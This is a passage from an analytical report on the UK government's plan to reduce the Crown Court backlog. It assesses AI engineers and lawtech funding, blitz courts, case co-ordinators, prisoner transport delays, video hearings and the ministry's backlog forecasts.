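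The unit's engineers have a better claim to success because people use what they build. But the talk that ZenML summarised gave no figures for time saved or errors avoided, and the speakers were recruiting at the time. The ministry could test this approach properly by comparing probation or court offices that have an engineer with similar offices that don't, and checking a year later whether staff still use the tools.

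The academy should be judged differently, because an intern may spend much of a six-month placement learning how the justice system works. Its main value is likely to be as a route into permanent jobs, which the ministry said interns could apply for "if available". The ministry should therefore count how many interns apply, how many are hired and how long they stay.

### Hiring on public pay

The Ministry of Justice admits that it struggles to recruit AI specialists, because private companies pay more and government hiring takes a long time. Applications for its first four forward deployed engineer posts closed on 24 June 2025, and the unit introduced three engineers in early November, 19 weeks later. The fourth may have started at another time, or the ministry may not have found anyone suitable.

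In September 2026 the Ministry of Justice was seeking five more senior engineers, at £75,674 to £85,257 in London. The bottom of that range had risen 3.5 per cent since June 2025 and the top only 2 per cent, so the ministry was not trying to outbid technology companies. Its pension is more generous, with an employer contribution of 28.97 per cent of salary, or almost £25,000 a year at the top of the range, but a young engineer may care more about current pay.

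Two changes could help the unit recruit. It planned interviews for the senior posts about every two weeks, which should shorten the wait for good candidates. It has also created a three-level career path, starting with junior engineers on £49,325 to £53,081 in London. The Ministry of Justice advertised four of these junior posts in June 2026 and promised to pair each recruit with a senior engineer. An academy intern who got one of the posts would earn at least £6,000 a year more. Training junior engineers is cheaper than competing for experienced specialists, but it takes years, and companies can still hire the engineers away once they are trained. The ministry has not published how many of the unit's staff leave.

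### Money for legal technology companies

Lammy promised £1.5 million a year for three years for legal technology, or "lawtech". The money goes to LawtechUK, a programme that had received £7.5 million since 2019, according to Legal Futures' *Lammy backs LawtechUK for next three years*. That averaged a little over £1 million a year, so the new funding is a modest increase before inflation. Two companies, CodeBase and Legal Geek, have run the programme since 2023, and the ministry planned to invite bids for the next contract later in 2026.

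As evidence of LawtechUK's success, Lammy said the number of British lawtech ventures had more than trebled from about 110 in 2019, an increase of at least 220. If LawtechUK had been responsible for all of them, each would have cost the public about £34,000, which is implausibly low. Private investment and the arrival of generative AI probably explain much more of the growth. A comparison of companies that LawtechUK helped with similar ones it didn't would be better evidence, but Lammy offered none.

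Legal technology could still help the criminal courts. The ministry's action plan describes a defence team at the Old Bailey that used software from the British company Luminance to review 10,000 documents and estimated that this saved £50,000 and four weeks of work. If other defence teams could do the same, some trials might be ready sooner, but criminal legal aid firms would need to afford the software.

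Garfield AI, a law firm that relies on AI, helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. The ministry hopes such services will settle disputes before they reach court, but they also make it cheaper to sue, so the County Court could receive more claims. This wouldn't affect the Crown Court's backlog.

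## How do blitz courts and case co-ordinators speed up cases?

Blitz courts hear many similar cases together over a short period, and case co-ordinators settle routine matters so that cases are ready for trial. Both measures need little new technology and are meant to stop courts losing time to trials that collapse on the morning they should start.

### How a blitz works

Suppose a patient pushed a paramedic in 2025, denies assault and has a trial date in 2029. If the case became part of a blitz, it would go roughly like this:

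1. Judges choose a type of case, such as assaults on emergency workers, and set aside courtrooms for it.
2. Prosecutors review every case in the group. They might drop the charge against the patient or accept a guilty plea to a lesser one.
3. The court brings the trial forward to a date a few weeks away, and the defence lawyer advises the patient on the evidence and the likely sentence.
4. The patient pleads guilty or confirms that a trial is still necessary.
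5. The court lists the remaining trials close together, so that if one falls through, another can start in the same room.

Under a 2021 plan reported by The Justice Gap, prosecutors and then a judge in each region would review cases, and only those that still needed a trial would go to the blitz courts.

The near trial date prompts guilty pleas by removing much of the hope that delay will make the case collapse. The Criminal Bar Association's *CBA Response to the Independent Review of Criminal Courts January 2025* (2025) gave that hope as a reason why some defendants don't admit their guilt.

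Many of these defendants would have pleaded guilty eventually. In the *Slynn Lecture June 2022* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2022), Lord Burnett, then Lord Chief Justice, estimated that around two thirds of trial cases end in guilty pleas. The court benefits mainly from hearing the plea early enough for staff to give the courtroom to another case.

Grouping similar cases makes it easier to replace a trial that falls through, because the same judge can usually hear the next one and one prosecution barrister can prepare several. If each trial has an even chance of going ahead, there is only about a 6 per cent chance that none of four short trials booked in one room will go ahead. Booking several trials together also means that some witnesses wait at court without giving evidence. In the London scheme, many of these witnesses are police officers and paramedics, who would otherwise be at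 work.

### The London scheme

Lammy chose assaults on emergency workers for the first London blitz. The capital had more than 2,000 such cases the year before, according to New Law Journal's *Fast lanes, J-AI & strategic listing to speed up justice* (2026). BBC News' *Ten cases a day* reported that over 600 were waiting for the blitz at the Central Criminal Court (the Old Bailey) when it was due to start in April 2026.

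The court set aside two courtrooms, one for cases from north London and one for cases from south London. Some of the cases had trial dates as late as 2030, according to *Assault emergency worker Pilot Scheme* (2026), a notice from the LCCSA, which represents London's criminal defence solicitors. The cases also include more serious charges, such as wounding an emergency worker with intent to cause serious harm.

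Sackman told MPs that the first blitz would have 500 sitting days, which is about a year's work for two courtrooms. To finish 600 cases, they would have to complete 1.2 per sitting day. The Crown Court as a whole managed 1.05 in late 2024, but its cases included murders and long frauds, so a court hearing mostly simple assaults ought to be faster.

Whether 500 days is enough depends heavily on how many defendants plead guilty. The table uses assumed times of half a sitting day for a case without a trial and two days for a trial.

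| Share of the 600 cases that end without a trial | Days for those cases | Days for trials | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 150 | 600 | 750 |
| Two thirds | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Four fifths | 240 | 240 | 480 |

On these assumptions, the usual two thirds would not be enough. The blitz would have to lead more defendants to plead guilty, or prosecutors to drop more cases, than normal.

The two courtrooms' results would show whether the scheme worked, but the ministry did not mention it in its October 2026 press release on court efficiency. It is therefore unclear from that release how many of the 600 cases are finished, how many ended in guilty pleas, or whether the blitz has moved on to other offences. Lammy had named drug possession and commercial burglary as possible next steps, while Sackman had listed sentencing hearings, breaches and trials with no civilian witnesses.

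### What earlier blitzes achieved

Ministers have said little about the results of earlier schemes. Sackman told MPs in March that previous blitzes had shown "positive results" in reducing the backlog, but gave no figures. When asked about Greater Manchester's "Trial Blitz" six months earlier, she had said only that such schemes could be effective in the short term (Sackman, 2025, *Crown Court*). The Bar Council, which represents barristers, wanted other areas to consider the Manchester scheme.

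Nottingham Crown Court holds blitz days twice a month. A BBC reporter watched Judge Michael Auty pass ten sentences there in about five hours, four of them for sex offences. These were sentencing hearings, so the day's total doesn't show whether a blitz produces more guilty pleas or shorter trials. Auty said magistrates could have dealt with some of the cases, which would have saved more Crown Court time than hearing them quickly.

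Liverpool is a better test of setting early trial dates. Judges there noticed that the trials most likely to collapse on the first day were simple drug and domestic abuse cases with defendants on bail. In June 2023 they launched Operation Expedite to bring these cases to trial quickly, ideally within 20 weeks, according to a blog post by Lindsay (2026). Storey reported in *'Blitz courts' to be introduced by ministers in biggest shake-up* that Lammy's plan was expected to draw on Liverpool's approach.

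Cases move faster in Liverpool than in Manchester. In the last quarter of 2025, the median Crown Court case in the area around Liverpool took 103 days to finish, compared with 168 in the area covering Manchester's two Crown Court centres, according to official figures in Parallel Parliament's *Crown Court*. But Liverpool's figure had risen from 76 a year earlier. In late March 2026, the first free date for a two-day trial of a defendant on bail was almost 11 months away in Liverpool and 15 months in Manchester. Fast-tracking may be one reason for Liverpool's shorter times, though the two areas could also differ in their cases, lawyers and courtrooms.

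Manchester's median had barely changed in a year, but its blitz may still have helped the people who had waited longest. When a court finishes a lot of very old cases, the median age of its completed cases rises for a while. The number of old cases still open would be a fairer measure.

Regional backlog figures don't show whether blitz courts work either. In the six months to March 2026, the backlog fell by 3.3 per cent in the North West and 2.3 per cent in the North East, both of which had blitz schemes. The Criminal Bar Association pointed out that it fell by more in Wales (3.7 per cent) and the South East (4.2 per cent).

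Blitzes in Canberra, Australia, have had mixed results. One in 2012 cleared a fifth of the city's outstanding criminal cases, according to The Canberra Times' *Blitz not a real fix say lawyers*. In a later "mini-blitz", the Chief Justice reminded more than 84 defendants that a guilty plea would earn a shorter sentence, but most still chose a trial, so a near trial date evidently doesn't always produce guilty pleas. Ben Aulich, a defence lawyer with 12 cases in the mini-blitz, called it a short-term fix and said the court needed another judge.

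### More cases, or a different order?

A blitz can make a court look more productive without increasing the amount of work it does. In ten free days, a courtroom could hear either ten one-day assault cases or two five-day robbery trials. A blitz on the assault cases would remove ten cases from the backlog instead of two, but the judge would work the same number of days, and the people in the robbery trials would wait longer.

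The London scheme could cause this kind of delay because its two courtrooms belong to the existing London Crown Court estate. Sackman said blitz courts were meant to increase the total number of cases completed, not divert resources from other cases, and that HMCTS monitors waiting times to avoid unintended delays elsewhere. The removal of the cap on sitting days partly supports this. The 500 days add capacity if the two rooms would otherwise have been empty, but if they would have held other trials, most of the gain for assault victims is a loss for people in those cases.

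Some earlier blitzes added capacity. In 2021, magistrates' courts opened extra rooms and turned quiet courts into trial courts, listing four or five short trials a day for a week or two. Lincolnshire and Northamptonshire freed about 200 hours for more urgent trials by moving traffic trials to Leicestershire, according to HMCTS's *Local court initiatives making a difference to our recovery* (2021). That gain came from using spare rooms, and grouping the cases made them easier to move.

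A blitz can also save time without extra courtrooms if it leads prosecutors to drop weak cases earlier or fills court time that would otherwise go unused. To measure the time saved, HMCTS could count the work completed across all of London's Crown Courts, giving longer cases more weight, as the Institute for Fiscal Studies did in its productivity study. It should also publish the waiting times it already monitors for other offences.

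Since October, blitzes have also had to follow the National Listing Framework. The easiest cases to group are often those that rest on police evidence, and these usually have low priority. A blitz on drug possession is therefore easier to justify in a spare courtroom than in one that could be used for a rape trial.

### Time to prepare and pressure to plead

Defence lawyers mostly support blitz courts. In June 2026, Andrew Thomas of the Criminal Bar Association listed them among the practical measures needed to reduce the backlog, along with stronger incentives to plead guilty. The association has also warned that there can be no shortcuts.

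On 3 April, the LCCSA told members that firms with cases in the first month would probably hear by early the following week. That could leave them less than four weeks to prepare for a trial that had been years away. The defendant's barrister may be busy on the new date, and a replacement would have even less time to read the papers. The association advised solicitors to watch for new dates, warn their clients and raise any problems with the case as early as possible.

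Olliers Solicitors (2012), a defence firm, raised similar worries when Manchester and Bolton began an early guilty plea scheme that year. It pointed out that lawyers would have to advise on serious charges much sooner, although the government had abolished a fee for that early work. Pay is still a problem, because a successful blitz cuts the income of the defence solicitors it depends on. They earn less when a client pleads guilty early, however much work the case has needed, according to Solicitors Journal's *Leveson Review demands investment in criminal courts*.

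A rushed defendant might also plead guilty to something they didn't do, or before anyone has looked into their mental health. The charity Revolving Doors fears that police and prosecutors are using the emergency worker offence against people in crisis who need care. It described a woman who had just been thrown out of a pub for fighting. She felt a hand on her shoulder and lashed out before realising it was a police officer's. The conviction ended her hopes of becoming a social worker. The charity can't tell how common such cases are, because the published data doesn't include the circumstances or the defendants' health.

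Lawyers can ask the judge for more time, which is the best answer to the worry about preparation. An innocent defendant may also benefit from an early trial, while witnesses still remember what happened and before the defendant is harmed by years on bail. The review that starts a blitz can also help if it leads prosecutors to drop a case that should never have reached court.

Leveson wanted judges to indicate the likely sentence for a guilty plea in almost every Crown Court case, even if the defence hadn't asked. The Judiciary of England and Wales rejected this in July, partly because it might push some defendants into pleas they would not otherwise enter. A blitz puts less direct pressure on defendants because it changes only the date, but they may still feel pressure to plead guilty if the date is too soon to get a psychiatric report. HMCTS could reduce this risk by setting a minimum notice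 period and recording how often defendants later try to withdraw their pleas.

### What case co-ordinators do

A blitz gets a group of cases ready once, whereas case co-ordinators do similar work all year round. They are court staff with delegated judicial powers, so they can make some routine decisions that would otherwise go to a judge. New Law Journal's examples are approving video links and extending deadlines.

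Suppose the prosecution in the pub fight case needs another week to send the defence some phone records. Without a co-ordinator, the request waits for a judge who is in court all day. A co-ordinator could check that the extra week still leaves the defence enough time before trial, grant it that morning, and ask why nobody has booked the interpreter. If the defence objected that the delay was unfair, the dispute should go to the judge.

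A working group of judges and criminal justice agencies concluded in 2026 that the existing rules on preparing cases were sound but that people followed them unevenly. Judges can call lawyers in for a hearing when they miss a deadline, but the hearing takes up court time. Leveson wanted courts to stop holding such hearings routinely, and the judges agreed. Case co-ordinators could do much of the chasing by phone and email instead.

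### The pilot and the £5 million

Lammy gave no results from the pilot when he promised in February to extend it to every Crown Court centre. The Ministry of Justice also gave none in October, when it announced up to £5 million for the extension.

In March 2025 the Victims' Commissioner urged the ministry to make evaluating the pilot a priority and to extend it only if it worked. She was still waiting for a response that October, according to her *Improving the victim experience of the criminal justice system* (2025). The ministry has claimed benefits without publishing evidence for them, though it may have some it hasn't released.

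£5 million shared equally among the 77 centres comes to about £65,000 each. If that has to last a year, it would pay for one or two people per centre, and a large court with several thousand open cases would need more.

The possible savings are also modest. In 2024, 714 trials were postponed because the prosecution was not ready, or about nine per court centre. Even good co-ordinators couldn't prevent all of these, since some evidence arrives late for reasons outside the court's control. Co-ordinators could save more time by prompting earlier guilty pleas and relieving judges of paperwork, so the pilot should have measured judges' time as well as failed trials.

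### Why both need courtrooms and lawyers

When a co-ordinator saves a judge an hour, the court can use it for hearings only if a courtroom, a clerk and two barristers are available. The Criminal Bar Association said in June that hundreds of courtrooms were closed every week, and blamed crumbling buildings and shortages of judges, barristers and staff. Ministry of Justice officials disagree about the judges, but the shortage of criminal lawyers is well documented. According to the ministry, advocates' absences caused 15 per cent of ineffective trials in 2024.

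Blitz courts can make better use of existing lawyers, because a barrister with three short cases in the same room doesn't have to travel between courts. But they bring trials forward into weeks when many barristers already have other work. A co-ordinator can spot a clash a month ahead and ask the judge for a different date, though the trial will still have to wait if no other barrister is free.

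## Can bus lanes and video links get defendants to their hearings on time?

A trial can't begin while the defendant is in a prison van, even if the courtroom is free and both barristers are prepared. The Prisoner Escort and Custody Service (PECS), which takes prisoners to court, relies on two private contractors, GEOAmey in Wales and the north of England and Serco in the south. PECS co-ordinates about 600,000 prisoner movements a year, according to the Bar Council's *Barristers’ observations on the late delivery of prisoners to court*.

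Lammy said in February that getting prisoners to court on time was "frankly, basic". He planned to speed up prison vans with bus lanes and green traffic lights, and to avoid some journeys by holding more hearings over video.

### From the prison cell to the dock

Suppose the man accused of the wounding outside the pub is in prison and his trial starts at 10am. Prison officers need to know that he is due in court and have him ready when the van comes. The van's crew may have to drop off other prisoners elsewhere before handing him to the court's cell staff. His barrister needs time to talk to him in the cells, and then an officer has to take him up to the dock.

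Barristers told the Bar Council about failures at every stage. Some prisons said they had never received the order to produce a defendant, or that the defendant had refused to come. In one case Serco said three men had refused to attend their sentencing, but one of them had phoned his solicitor at 8am, worried because nobody had collected him. A transport crew turned back for a health and safety booklet, so a man on trial for attempted murder missed the start of the judge's summary of the evidence. At a court in the Midlands, the cells smelled so strongly of fresh paint that staff refused to accept prisoners, which stopped cases in about ten courtrooms.

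A late van can also delay hearings for prisoners who arrived on time. Leveson found that the officers who guard the dock also work on the vans, so a court may not have enough officers until the last van arrives. The Criminal Bar Association says some courts, including the Old Bailey, have too few staff to bring defendants up from the cells, a problem known as "dock failure".

Staff shortages probably contribute to late arrivals. In an April 2026 survey by the GMB union, 93 per cent of the Serco escort staff who replied in the East of England said courts and vehicle depots had too few staff and vans. The union wants the government to take the work back from contractors, so it has an interest in the result, but barristers have made the same complaint.

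### What the official figures count

The ministry's figures for 2025 give very different impressions of how often prisoners are late.

| What the figure counts | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Prisoners delivered on time, counting only delays that were the contractor's fault | 99.91% |
| Prisoners delivered on time, whoever caused the delay | 98.19% |
| Reported delays to hearings and trials | 1,297 |
| Delays in England that were the contractor's fault | 294 |
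| Crown Court trials that needed a new date because PECS did not produce the defendant | 176 |
| Magistrates' court trials that needed a new date for the same reason | 885 |

The first three figures come from *Prisoner Escorts* (Sackman, 2026), a written answer to an MP. The fourth comes from Sackman's answer of 9 March, and the last two come from the answer of 30 March.

The contractors' score is so high partly because it excludes delays that others cause. If a prison brings a defendant to the van an hour late, he misses the start of his trial but the contractor still meets its target. When the contractor is to blame, it pays a penalty of over £600 for every 15 minutes of delay in the Crown Court. The penalty gives contractors a strong reason to be punctual, but also to dispute who caused a delay.

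Small differences between high percentages matter when a court receives many prisoners. At a court that expects 20 a day, an on-time rate of 99.91 per cent would mean one late arrival about every 11 weeks, while a rate of 98.19 per cent would mean one about every three days.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The Justice Gap reported that the ministry had compared 310 contractor delays with 347,688 prisoners taken to court, which gives the same 99.91 per cent. If 98.19 per cent of those prisoners arrived on time, about 6,300 were late, nearly five times the number of reported delays. Some late arrivals may not have delayed a hearing, but courts may also have failed to report many that did.

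The number of lost trials also suggests that there were more than 1,297 delays. Courts blamed PECS for 1,061 ineffective trials in 2025. If there were only 1,297 delays, four out of five would have led to an ineffective trial, leaving just 236 for every short delay and every other kind of hearing.

Barristers reported 213 delays at 69 courts to the Bar Council between 12 February and 8 June 2026. The survey can't show what share of prisoners arrive late, because barristers chose whether to respond and two of them could have reported the same incident. But it is good evidence that delays are widespread, and it includes short delays, which figures for lost trials leave out. The Lay Observers monitor the treatment of prisoners in transit and in court cells. Their report *Broken journeys broken system* (2025) describes a prisoner who reached Birmingham Crown Court 45 minutes late and had to go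 straight into the courtroom.

A barrister said that in one five-week trial, the five defendants never all arrived on time and the court lost at least an hour every day. Those delays add up to about 25 hours, or more than seven average sitting days, but the trial did not count as ineffective.

The prison service has checked its own data for 15 courts, but the results are confidential. It is now comparing barristers' individual reports with its records, which should show whether the delays are missing from the data or the service attributes them to someone else. Blame seems to be shifting, since total reported delays rose by 21 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while those attributed to contractors in England fell by 37 per cent.

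### Bus lanes and green lights

Prison vans can already use bus lanes in Manchester, Salford, Bristol and Nottingham. Lightwood told an MP in *Bus Lanes* (2025) that local traffic authorities decide who may use their bus lanes, so other councils could allow this too. Ministers can only encourage them to. In February UK Parliament published Lammy's promise to work with the Department for Transport on guidance for every council. An MP then asked which other councils planned to join, but Sackman named none in her answer of 9 March.

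Lammy also announced a pilot with Transport for London, which runs the capital's main roads and traffic lights. He said vans would be able to use the technology that turns lights green as emergency vehicles approach. Two weeks later Sackman described a more modest-sounding scheme to retime about 300 traffic lights on three routes so that vans are more likely to get a green light.

A traffic light that detects prison vans affects other road users only when a van is near, while retiming a whole route affects them whether or not one is coming. Retiming helps all the traffic on the route but can mean longer waits on the roads that cross it.

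Neither the ministry nor Transport for London appears to have published results from the pilot. The four cities with bus lane schemes don't seem to have published before-and-after journey times either. The closest evidence comes from a London trial with vehicles that take patients to hospital. Journeys became faster, patients missed fewer appointments and buses were no slower, according to Transport for London's *Non-emergency ambulances, police cars and fire vehicles to use TfL bus lanes* (2023). Prison vans would probably also save some time, though a van from a distant prison may spend much of its journey on roads without bus lanes.

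### How much of the delay happens on the road?

Traffic is probably a minor cause of the worst delays. The official figures don't separate it from other causes, but of the 213 delays in the barristers' reports, 124 lasted two hours or more, and 52 of those lasted at least five. A clear road might save a van 10 or 20 minutes, which wouldn't make up for leaving the prison at 1pm.

Most of the explanations that barristers heard involved vans that left late or went somewhere else first, prisoners who had supposedly refused to come, or missing paperwork. In about a third of cases nobody gave a reason, so traffic could account for some of those. Fifteen of the reports came from courts in Manchester, Nottingham and Bristol, even though vans can use bus lanes there.

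Bus lanes are still worth having because they cost little and even ten minutes can matter. One barrister complained that an "on time" arrival often means five minutes before the hearing, too late for a proper conversation with the client. Better staffing at prisons and in court cells would probably prevent more of the long delays than bus lanes would.

### The ministers' oversight body

Lammy's plan addresses the rest of the journey through a new oversight body, chaired by the ministers for courts and prisons. It had started work by 20 April 2026. Its job is to review the whole transfer from prison to dock and press the organisations involved to improve.

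According to *Prisoner Escorts* (Richards, 2025), ministers already received reports on PECS every three months, and PECS managers met other agencies on partnership boards. Those reports concentrated on suppliers' performance. The new body can also ask why a prison didn't have a defendant ready or why a court had nobody to staff the dock. This is an improvement, because no contractor can fix those problems alone.

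The body doesn't appear to have published any findings or targets. A useful first step would be to record when the prison had each prisoner ready, when the van left, when it reached the court and when the prisoner entered the dock. If the man in the pub case was ready at 7.30, left at 9.15, arrived at 10 and entered the dock at 10.20, most of the delay happened before the van left. The ministry is developing a reporting app that could collect these times automatically.

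### Which hearings can move to video?

A late van can't delay a defendant who appears by video. Leveson described the number of journeys as a fundamental problem and recommended more hearings by live link, a secure video connection that lets someone take part from elsewhere.

Lammy told MPs that new guidance from judges would promote a "remote first" principle. *Live Links in Criminal Courts* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026), the guidance that the Lady Chief Justice issued on 6 July, is more selective. It sets out what courts should normally do from 1 October, but judges can depart from it in the interests of justice. Under the guidance, "administrative convenience alone" does not justify using video.

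| Hearing | Usual arrangement for an adult in custody | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| First hearing in a magistrates' court | Video | The police station must have the staff and equipment |
| Plea and trial preparation hearing | In person | The judge can allow video if, for example, lawyer and client can talk privately before and after |
| Other preliminary hearings, such as bail applications | Video | The judge can order the defendant to attend |
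| Trial | In person | The judge can allow video, for example for a vulnerable defendant held far away, but must give reasons |
| Sentencing | Video, or in person if a victim is expected to attend | The judge also considers the seriousness of the sentence and any dispute about the facts |
| Confiscation of criminal proceeds | Video | The judge can order the defendant to attend |

Defendants should normally attend every hearing in person if they are under 18, need an interpreter, or are on bail and the court requires them to attend. Those on bail don't need a prison van.

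Suppose the man in the pub case has a first hearing, a plea hearing, two short preliminary hearings, a three-day trial and a sentencing hearing that the victim attends. Without video, he would have to go to court on eight days. Under the guidance, he would normally go on five. Courts already held many preliminary hearings by video, so the guidance will remove fewer journeys than this example suggests.

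Trials stay in person, so the guidance can't directly reduce the number lost because a defendant doesn't arrive. But it could help indirectly by leaving more vans and escort staff for the prisoners who still have to travel.

The judges kept plea hearings in person because, in their experience, meeting face to face helps resolve cases early. Leveson had also left these hearings out of his proposal for more video. If the judges are right, moving plea hearings online would save a van journey but might lead to more late guilty pleas, which waste far more court time.

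The guidance could also reduce confusion. In a 2025 survey of barristers, 40 per cent said courts' inconsistent approach to remote hearings had caused them problems in the previous three months, while 22 per cent mentioned late prisoners.

### First hearings from a police station

On 12 October the Ministry of Justice announced a £17.4 million pilot of virtual remand hearings in at least four police force areas. Defendants held in police custody will appear before magistrates by video from the police station. If the court refuses bail, a van can take them straight to prison.

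Some police stations already hold these hearings, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales, and the pilot is meant to identify the staffing and practical problems that stop others from doing so.

One of those problems is who supervises the defendant. Webster reported that Leveson had suggested PECS contractors should run the hearings in police stations. A UK government impact assessment had already supported giving escort officers that role. But officers can't drive vans or guard docks while they are supervising video hearings, so the pilot should measure the total staff time it uses as well as the journeys it saves.

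The ministry said "early predictions" suggested that the technology could help with the backlog, but gave no figures. Any direct benefit would be in the magistrates' courts, where these hearings take place. The pilot would help the Crown Court mainly if it freed vans and staff for trials there.

### Virtual courts in London and Sheffield

A separate pilot in London and Sheffield lets everyone take part remotely, including the judge. London has a quarter of the Crown Court backlog, and a judge elsewhere with a free afternoon could handle a London sentencing hearing without travelling. Scottish Legal News reported that the pilot covers sentencing and case management but not trials. Carolino (2026) reports in *UK justice ministry rolls out technology for remote hearings pilot* that people can ask for a hearing in person, and that the ministry will expand the scheme only after an evaluation and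 with judges' approval.

This makes better use of judges' time but doesn't add to it. It also depends on equipment that many lawyers distrust. In a Law Society survey, one in five respondents said court technology was "not at all" fit for purpose, and some complained of too few working plug sockets.

Neither October pilot has any published results yet. Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2026), a summary of what witnesses told MPs in April, mentions an efficiency gain of about 6 per cent from unlimited sitting days and virtual hearings. That figure combines the two measures, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from virtual hearings.

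### What could defendants lose?

The Law Society supports better court technology but objects to routinely holding first hearings remotely. It is also concerned about lawyers routinely giving remote advice to clients in police stations. It says both could undermine fairness, stop defendants from taking part effectively and even make the system less efficient.

The worry about efficiency is plausible, because the court may have to repeat a hearing if the defendant can't hear properly or hasn't had enough time with a lawyer. The stakes can also be high, since the court may decide at a first hearing whether someone goes to prison to await trial, and the guidance allows it to move straight from a video hearing to sentencing if that is in the interests of justice.

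The charity Transform Justice argues that a defendant sentenced at court can talk to a lawyer before the hearing, and afterwards about what the sentence means and whether to appeal, while one who appears by video from prison has only a prison officer in the room. The charity accepts that more video would probably reduce delays from late vans, but thinks there are much better ways to make the vans more efficient.

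The judges' guidance addresses some of these objections. It says courts should not use a link unless the equipment works, and it requires adequate private conversations before and after a sentencing hearing. It also accepts that 15 minutes before a plea hearing will rarely be enough in a complex case. These protections depend on police stations and prisons having enough private rooms and staff, and the judiciary says it is still working to improve access to these conversations for defendants in custody.

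Travelling to court can also make it harder for defendants to take part. Kirsty Brimelow, who chairs the Bar Council, has described prisoners waking very early, spending hours in small vans and not always getting enough food or water. A tired defendant who sees a barrister for five minutes in the cells may be worse off than one who has half an hour on a good video link. Video will often be kinder for a short hearing about deadlines, but it is harder to justify when the defendant has to decide on a plea or understand a prison sentence.

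Leveson wanted the evaluation of remote first hearings to cover the quality of justice as well as the process. The police areas in the pilot could test this by holding hearings by video on randomly chosen days and in person on the rest. Researchers could then compare how many defendants in each group had a lawyer, got bail, pleaded guilty or later tried to change their plea, and ask defendants afterwards what they thought the court had decided.

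## How much of the backlog can the plan remove?

In his February speech, Lammy forecast that the Crown Court backlog in 2035 would be about 200,000 cases if the government did nothing, 174,000 with the extra money, and 87,000 with both the money and the court reforms. All three figures are higher than the backlog of almost 80,000 when he spoke, so on these forecasts the money and reforms would prevent a much larger backlog but would not reduce the existing one.

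Lammy added that making the courts more efficient would help the government "really bear down on the caseload". He did not say how much greater efficiency would reduce the backlog, or how much AI would, though he was there to promote AI. The Ministry of Justice did have a figure for efficiency as a whole, in an annex to its *Criminal Court Reform* factsheet that forecasts the backlog for each March.

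| March | No extra investment | Investment | Investment and efficiency | Investment and reform | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 84,000 | 84,000 | 84,000 | 84,000 | 84,000 |
| 2028 | 106,000 | 104,000 | 100,000 | 104,000 | 100,000 |
| 2029 | 119,000 | 113,000 | 106,000 | 89,000 | 83,000 |
| 2030 | 134,000 | 123,000 | 111,000 | 92,000 | 82,000 |
| 2032 | 162,000 | 144,000 | 120,000 | 91,000 | 70,000 |
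| 2035 | 205,000 | 174,000 | 133,000 | 87,000 | 49,000 |

Only the last column shows a backlog well below the one Lammy described, and 49,000 cases is still more than the court had before the pandemic. Without reform, the backlog keeps growing even if the courts become more efficient.

The ministry assumed in its forecasts that efficiency would improve by about 5 per cent by 2028/29 and by about 10 per cent from 2030/31. The factsheet doesn't show how much of this gain the ministry expected from AI and how much from case co-ordinators, new listing rules or prison vans arriving on time.

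### How the ministry made its forecasts

The Ministry of Justice explained its method in an impact assessment, *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Structural Criminal Court Reform)* (2026). Analysts took records of cases the Crown Court received or completed between 2018 and 2024 and scaled them up to represent 2028/29. They then simulated which cases each reform would affect and how much court time it would save. For each period, they added the expected new cases to the backlog and subtracted the expected completions.

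In the assessment, the ministry expects new cases to need 139,000 sitting days a year by March 2030, while the court will be able to sit for about 117,000. Without reform, the backlog grows in the forecasts because of this shortfall of 22,000 days a year. The reforms would cut demand by about 27,000 days, to slightly less than the court could handle.

These forecasts depend heavily on how many cases arrive. If demand stayed at its current level of 130,000 days a year, the backlog without reform would reach 138,000 in 2035 instead of 174,000. That difference of 36,000 is almost as large as the 41,000 cases that efficiency removes in the table, so misjudging how many people the police and prosecutors will charge could matter nearly as much as all the courts' efficiency gains. With higher demand, the backlog would reach 204,000.

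The ministry describes the part of its forecast beyond five years as "illustrative and experimental". Lammy quoted the 2035 figures without that warning.

The forecasts already look too high. The Ministry of Justice expected 84,000 open cases in March 2026, about 4,000 more than the first published count, which the Bar Council reported. To reach the 93,000 forecast for March 2027, the backlog would have to grow by about 12,000 in the nine months from June 2026, after barely growing in the previous six. The ministry had recently raised its forecasts. Its *Crown Court open caseload projections*, published in July 2025, gave a central estimate of 104,500 for March 2029, compared with 113,000 in the newer forecast with investment.

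In June 2026 the Criminal Bar Association cited the steadier backlog when it complained that ministers had announced the jury changes "without a shred of evidence" that they were needed. The two better quarters make the lower forecast of demand more believable and weaken the claim that the only alternative to reform was a backlog of 200,000. But two quarters are too few to confirm or rule out a forecast for 2035, and a stable backlog of 80,000 would leave people waiting as long as they do now.

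### How much can extra money buy?

The courts and tribunals received a record settlement of £2.78 billion for 2026/27, with funding agreed for three years. The Magistrates' Association's *Extra funding for magistrates' courts welcome but more still to do* (2026) puts the additional money for the Crown Court and magistrates' courts at £247 million, which pays for more sitting days, repairs, and digital and video equipment.

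The Lord Chancellor and the Lady Chief Justice agree each year how many days the Crown Court will sit. For 2026/27 they set no financial limit, which is what Lammy meant by "unlimited sitting days". But the Ministry of Justice estimated that the court could manage at most 113,000 days that year. The ministry had funded 111,250 days the year before, so removing the cap adds up to 1,750 days, or 1.6 per cent. At about one completed case per day, the court could complete around 1,800 more cases.

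Each extra court day needs a judge, a usable courtroom, court staff and lawyers for both sides. Leveson wrote in his overview to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts that shortages of court staff and advocates were already delaying trials. The government has increased criminal legal aid by £92 million a year for solicitors and £34 million for advocates, and it is making four temporary courts from the pandemic permanent. Higher fees may persuade some lawyers to stay, but new barristers take years to train.

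The forecasts assume that capacity will reach 117,000 days by 2028/29, about 5 per cent more than in 2025/26. The ministry calls this a planning assumption, and ministers and judges still have to agree the number each year. If the court stayed at 113,000 days, even the full set of reforms would barely let it keep up with new cases.

The Law Society Gazette reported that Sackman, the courts minister, said the backlog needed "nothing short of throwing the kitchen sink at it". The Bar Council also wanted ministers to act urgently on the extra sitting days, but thought the jury changes were unnecessary and would use up resources without reducing the backlog.

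### The plan for trials without juries

Lammy's most disputed proposal was the Crown Court Bench Division, in which a judge would try cases without a jury. At the first plea hearing, a judge would estimate the likely sentence. If it was three years or less, and magistrates' courts could also hear the offence, the case would go to the new division. The rule would have covered people already waiting for a jury trial, and the Bar Council warned that this could lead to legal challenges.

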